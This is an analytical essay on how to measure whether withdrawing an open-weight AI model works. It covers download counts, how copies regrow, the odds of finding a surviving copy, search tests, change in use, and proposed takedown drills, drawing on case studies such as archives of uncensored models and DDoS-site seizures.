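If a carmaker recalls 1,000 cars and the completion rate is 61%, 390 cars still have the fault. The rate is a good measure of the remaining danger because the maker knows how many cars are affected, that number can't grow, and an unrepaired car can't produce faulty cars elsewhere. The owner is also usually one of the people in danger, and so has a reason to get the repair. With open weights, the developer doesn't know how many copies exist, anyone who has a copy can make more, and the person holding a copy usually isn't one of the people in danger.

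### Downloads are not copies

The download count is the published number that most resembles N. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that a model's page can contain many files, so the platform counts every request for one or a few of them, by default a small settings file. The count includes requests for a file's details that don't fetch the file itself. A program that checks every morning whether the model has changed can therefore add a download a day without copying the weights again.

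Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says that its download figures include repeat requests from the same user. Developers on the company's top business plan can buy a log of individual requests, but the log is anonymised, so it might help them count downloaders but not contact them.

Other errors make the download count too low. Lambert and Brand (2026), who tracked about 1,500 leading open language models in *The ATOM Report*, point out that a company can download a model once, store it on its own servers and run a large operation from that copy. Cloud companies do the same. Automated tests and bots inflate the count, especially for small models.

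Lambert and Brand find that downloads follow the same trends as other data on use, so they are good enough for judging whether one family of models is more popular than another. But calculating a completion rate requires the actual number of copies. Suppose a developer records a million downloads and confirms 20,000 deletions. If 900,000 of the downloads were automatic repeats and nobody made further copies, the completion rate is 20%. If each download led to five copies, it is 0.4%.

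### How quickly copies return

Even a correct count would soon be out of date. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the original model's refusals. It also found 8,164 compressed versions of these modified models, about 2.4 for each. The account that makes the most compressed versions takes requests from the public, so if a platform deletes one version, someone can ask for another, provided anyone still has the weights.

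Some model families are much larger. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps an IBM language model and its 146 derivatives. Deleting IBM's page for the original model would remove 1 of the 147, or 0.7%.

The effect of this growth on a withdrawal is easy to calculate. The numbers here are illustrations, since nobody has measured the growth rate for a withdrawn model. If a withdrawal removes a fraction f of the copies once, 1 − f of them remain. If those grow at a steady rate g, the total is back where it started after a time t:

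*t = ln(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ g*

If copies of a model double every week, removing 90% of them sets their spread back by about 3.3 weeks, removing 99% by 6.6 weeks, and removing 99.9% by 10 weeks. Finding 90% of the remaining copies gets harder each time, but each round adds the same 3.3 weeks.

Weekly doubling probably can't last beyond the first weeks of a popular release. Lambert and Brand report slower growth, with total downloads of the models they track rising sixfold in the year to March 2026. If copies of one model grew that fast after 90% were removed, the number would be back to its earlier level in about 15 months. The sixfold figure covers many models, including new releases, so it is only a rough guide.

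The formula also assumes that the withdrawal doesn't change the growth rate. Growth might slow because platforms reject new uploads, or speed up because news of the withdrawal makes people want a copy. Growth must also stop once everyone who wants the model has it.

Continued removal works better than a single sweep. If copies doubled every week, platforms would have to remove half of them each week to keep the number level. If copies grew sixfold a year, removing 14% a month would be enough. A removal figure therefore needs a date, and the developer should publish an updated figure a month or two later.

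### One copy can supply everyone

Anyone who finds a surviving copy can use it in place of a deleted one. One server with a gigabit connection could send out a small model's 14-gigabyte file about 770 times a day, and on a peer-to-peer network the people downloading it would share that work. The important question is whether someone who wants the model can still find a copy.

Suppose a share s of the places that used to offer the model still do, and a searcher tries n of them at random:

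*chance of finding a copy = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ*

If 10% of the sources survive and the searcher tries 20, the chance of finding a copy is 88%. A 90% completion rate would be excellent for a car recall, but here it barely slows the searcher down. If only 1% survive, the chance falls to 18%, though a searcher who tries 200 sources still has an 87% chance. To keep the chance below 10% for someone who tries 20 sources, the withdrawal would have to remove about 99.5% of all sources.

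Real searchers don't try sources at random, and they probably do better than this. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a board on the forum 4chan where people ask for fake sexual images of real people. The researchers collected 4,216 working links to models, 1,451 of them to models their publishers described as sexually explicit. Of the explicit ones, 98.7% were on a single public archive that keeps models removed from other platforms. Anyone who knows the archive's address needs to try only one source. For that reason, the paper does not name the archive.

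The researchers also found that the original platforms had deleted 63.0% of the models shared through that archive at least once. This is good evidence that deleted models can remain available, but it doesn't show what share of them do. The researchers collected links that still worked, many of them to a site that exists to preserve deleted models, so they missed any models that had disappeared for good.

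### When the holder is the danger

A completion rate also counts every holder equally, although some holders of a model may be the source of the danger. In the earlier example, 88% of holders deleted the model, but all 20 people the developer was worried about kept it.

Publicizing the withdrawal of an AI model can backfire. If a developer announces that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, criminals also learn which file to save, whereas a notice that a baby sleeper is dangerous doesn't make parents want one. The developer still has to warn ordinary users to stop using the model, but it may not need to describe the ability in much detail.

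People who want to misuse a model also differ in how hard they will try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that removing a model from platforms significantly hinders many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still get copies that others have stored or uploaded elsewhere. A useful measure has to specify whose effort it measures.

### Counting the copies on platforms

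A developer can't count every copy of a model, but it can list the copies on public platforms and record how many disappear and when. It should make the list before the withdrawal starts, because copies that disappear before they are listed, or appear afterwards, make the percentage withdrawn hard to interpret.

10a Labs' method shows how much work this measurement takes. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They had an AI model sort the 17,727 results, and it classified 12,360 as relevant. Nobody checked a sample of the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The search also didn't cover other model platforms, such as the Chinese site ModelScope.

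The list has to include derivatives of derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two steps from the original. The list also needs compressed re-uploads, because they are the copies people can run most easily. Lambert and Brand leave these out of their count of derivatives, which is sensible for measuring which models developers build on.

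Uploaders can also hide where a model came from. Casper and colleagues report that watermarks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as compression or further training. Working out how models are related from their weights alone would take millions of pairwise comparisons on a platform the size of Hugging Face.

Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many copies a list misses. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. Suppose one team finds 200 copies, another finds 150, and 120 are on both lists. The estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 120, or 250. If platforms then delete 180 of the first team's 200 copies, the developer could report 90% removal, but platforms would have removed only 72% of the estimated total, assuming they deleted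 none of the others. The true share may be lower, because two teams that use similar keywords will miss the same well-hidden copies.

A list can also help direct the work. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions that 10a Labs found, so a request to a few people could remove a large share of the copies. The firm argues from the number of repackaged copies that deleting an original model barely reduces its availability. That inference is reasonable, but the firm didn't track any model's availability before and after a deletion. One of the three accounts, with 936 compressed versions, disappeared from Hugging Face after the firm collected its data. A repeat search could show how many of those versions are still available elsewhere.

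Removal speed is easier to record than a completion rate, since a developer knows when it sent each removal request and can check when the page went down. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes a group effort to archive more than 5,000 image models and re-upload them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite several removal requests.

Delay matters because people keep downloading in the meantime. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) used a year of moderation records from five platforms to simulate how illegal posts spread. In the simulation, removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw a post, but removal after the delays the platforms recorded did not. People download a model over a much longer period than they read a post, so removing it after two weeks could still prevent many downloads.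 It would do much less to prevent copying, because people can save a model within hours, as they did with WizardLM-2.

### Searching as a user would

Residual access is how easily someone who wants a withdrawn model can still obtain and run it. The direct way to measure it is to ask people to try.

Meat inspectors check whether businesses still have recalled meat on offer. GAO describes CPSC staff also visiting shops to see that a product is off the shelves and a recall notice is on display. To run a similar check for a model, a researcher would recruit testers with different levels of skill and give each the model's name, an ordinary computer and a time limit for finding a copy. Some would search before the withdrawal, as a baseline. Different people would search a day, a week and a month afterwards, since anyone who has already found a copy knows where to look. The researcher would record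 who succeeded and how long it took.

In a hypothetical test, all 40 testers find the model in two minutes before the withdrawal. A week after it, 4 of 20 ordinary users find the model within an hour, compared with 18 of 20 experienced programmers, who take 25 minutes on average. The withdrawal has kept most ordinary users out and delayed the programmers who found the model by an average of 23 minutes. The combined success rate of 55% would not show this difference.

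Small tests can't prove that a model is gone. Even if none of 20 testers finds a copy, the true success rate for similar people could be as high as about 14%, because at that rate all 20 would fail one time in twenty. Testers also have less reason to persist than a criminal, so a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one.

A copy counts only if the tester could run it. Testers can usually run small models, and Lambert and Brand find that models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of downloads. For the largest models, the cost of hardware may be a bigger obstacle than finding a copy.

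To keep testers from ending up with a dangerous model, the researcher could have them stop at the download page and check the file against the developer's published fingerprint. Altered copies won't match the fingerprint, so a specialist would have to examine those on a secure machine. The report should leave out the addresses that worked, as the 4chan study did.

### Measuring the change in use

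For a fault that harms ordinary users, it matters less whether copies exist than how often people run them. Suppose a share h of a model's use goes through hosts that cooperate with the withdrawal, the hosts cut a share k of that use, and a share m of the users they cut off move to other copies of the same model:

*fall in use = h × k × (1 − m)*

If 80% of a model's use goes through cooperating hosts and they cut 95% of it, the withdrawal at first stops 76% of all use. If 30% of the users who lost access then move to other copies and use them as much as before, about 23 percentage points of that use return, leaving a net drop of 53%.

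In this example, keeping users from moving reduces use more than perfecting the cut does. If the hosts cut 100% instead of 95%, the fall in use goes from 53% to 56%. If the cut stays at 95% but only 20% of users move, the fall is 61%. A developer that can make a safe replacement may therefore do more good by offering it than by pursuing the last few hosts. Accidental data leaks, as in the earlier example, would fall by about the same share as use.

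Cloud companies know how many requests they handle, and some of the figures are public. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, gave Lambert and Brand monthly data on its ten most used open models. In those data, Meta's share of the traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, although Meta hadn't withdrawn its Llama models. Users had moved to newer models, mostly Chinese ones, and a model outside the top ten counts as zero. If Meta had withdrawn Llama in early 2025, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the withdrawal look like a complete success.

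The developer therefore needs to estimate what use would have been without the withdrawal. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, made this kind of estimate for the closure of MrDeepfakes, a site for fake sexual images of real people. It shut in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against such images. The researchers counted weekly activity on three other sites over 48 weeks. For each site they built a synthetic control, a mix of other kinds of pornography on the same site, weighted to match the deepfake activity before the closure. They used the mix's activity after the closure to estimate what the deepfake activity would otherwise have been.

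Deepfake activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites, so the closure and the bill didn't suppress it there. On one site the rise began before either event, which makes it harder to attribute to them. The comparison also leaves out activity that ended when MrDeepfakes closed, so it can't show whether total activity rose or fell.

The same method could work for a withdrawn model, with similar models that are still available as the control. But people who give up the withdrawn model will often switch to one of those. If this raises use of the control models by 10%, the researcher will assume that use of the withdrawn model would also have grown by 10% without the withdrawal, and will overstate the withdrawal's effect.

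### When the measures disagree

One police operation shows how much these measures can differ. In December 2022, law enforcement agencies began seizing websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a victim's site offline by flooding it with traffic. Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that more than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. The operation was close to a failure when judged by the number of sites removed.

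The sites that came back had lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, perhaps because customers didn't know the new addresses. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave of seizures. A second wave had little effect, and the market as a whole recovered within about six weeks. A researcher who looked only at traffic to the returning sites would have thought the operation was a lasting success.

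The number of attacks is the best of these measures because it reflects the harm directly, much as estimates of illnesses averted did for food. Attacks that used a particular AI model are harder to count, because a victim of fraud or hacking usually can't tell which model the attacker used, if any.

The right measure for a model withdrawal depends mainly on the danger:

| Measure | Best suited to | Main weakness |
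|---|---|---|
| Share of listed copies removed, with dates | Checking that platforms are doing their part | Misses copies that nobody listed |
| Time and skill needed to find and run a copy | Deliberate misuse | Testers may give up sooner than criminals |
| Change in use | Accidental harm by ordinary users | Private use is invisible |
| Harm counted directly | Either kind, if someone records the harm | Hard to trace to one model |

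A large fall in use is weak evidence that a withdrawal has reduced misuse. In the example above, 47% of the original use continues, and people who want the model for its dangerous ability probably already run private copies or will switch to them. Residual access is also a poor guide to accidental harm. A model that an expert can find in ten minutes may cause almost no accidents if every cloud company and app has stopped using it.

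### Takedown drills

Few recent proposals deal with measurement. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) argues that a legal power to switch models off can work fully only for hosted ones, so any requirement to evaluate open weights should apply before publication. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, as Özcan and colleagues describe it, similarly encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, because misuse is hard to monitor afterwards. Both approaches make sense, but they leave a regulator with nothing to measure if a fault turns up later.

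*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes playbooks for AI incidents. Its suggestions for model providers include cutting off access and reverting to an earlier, safe version. Those steps suit hosted models. The playbooks could also cover open weights by listing the platforms to contact and the measurements to take. Nobody seems to have published a plan for rehearsing the withdrawal of an open-weight model.

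A rehearsal would be easy to design. A developer could take a harmless model and, with the platforms' agreement, have a separate team upload altered copies of it under other names. The developer would then announce a withdrawal on a set date, and the platforms' ordinary staff would have to find the copies. Because the team would know how many copies it had uploaded, the developer could calculate the true completion rate, which isn't possible in a real withdrawal.

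Suppose the team plants 50 copies, and the platforms find all 20 exact duplicates, 9 of the 20 compressed copies and 1 of the 10 merged with other models. The overall rate is 60%, but the breakdown is more useful, because the platforms would learn from it that matching fingerprints works and that they have almost no way of finding merged models. Test searchers could look for the same copies, and the developer could see how long each platform took to reply.

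A drill would be less useful for predicting how many people would try to save a model. Few people will bother to back up a harmless model, so copies would reappear more slowly than after a real withdrawal, and the drill would make withdrawal look more effective than it is. Measuring how many people try to save a model requires a real withdrawal, with the list of copies and the baseline searches ready beforehand. Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice would have been a good opportunity, but someone had published a backup by the end of the day, and any researcher who started counting after that had missed the baseline.
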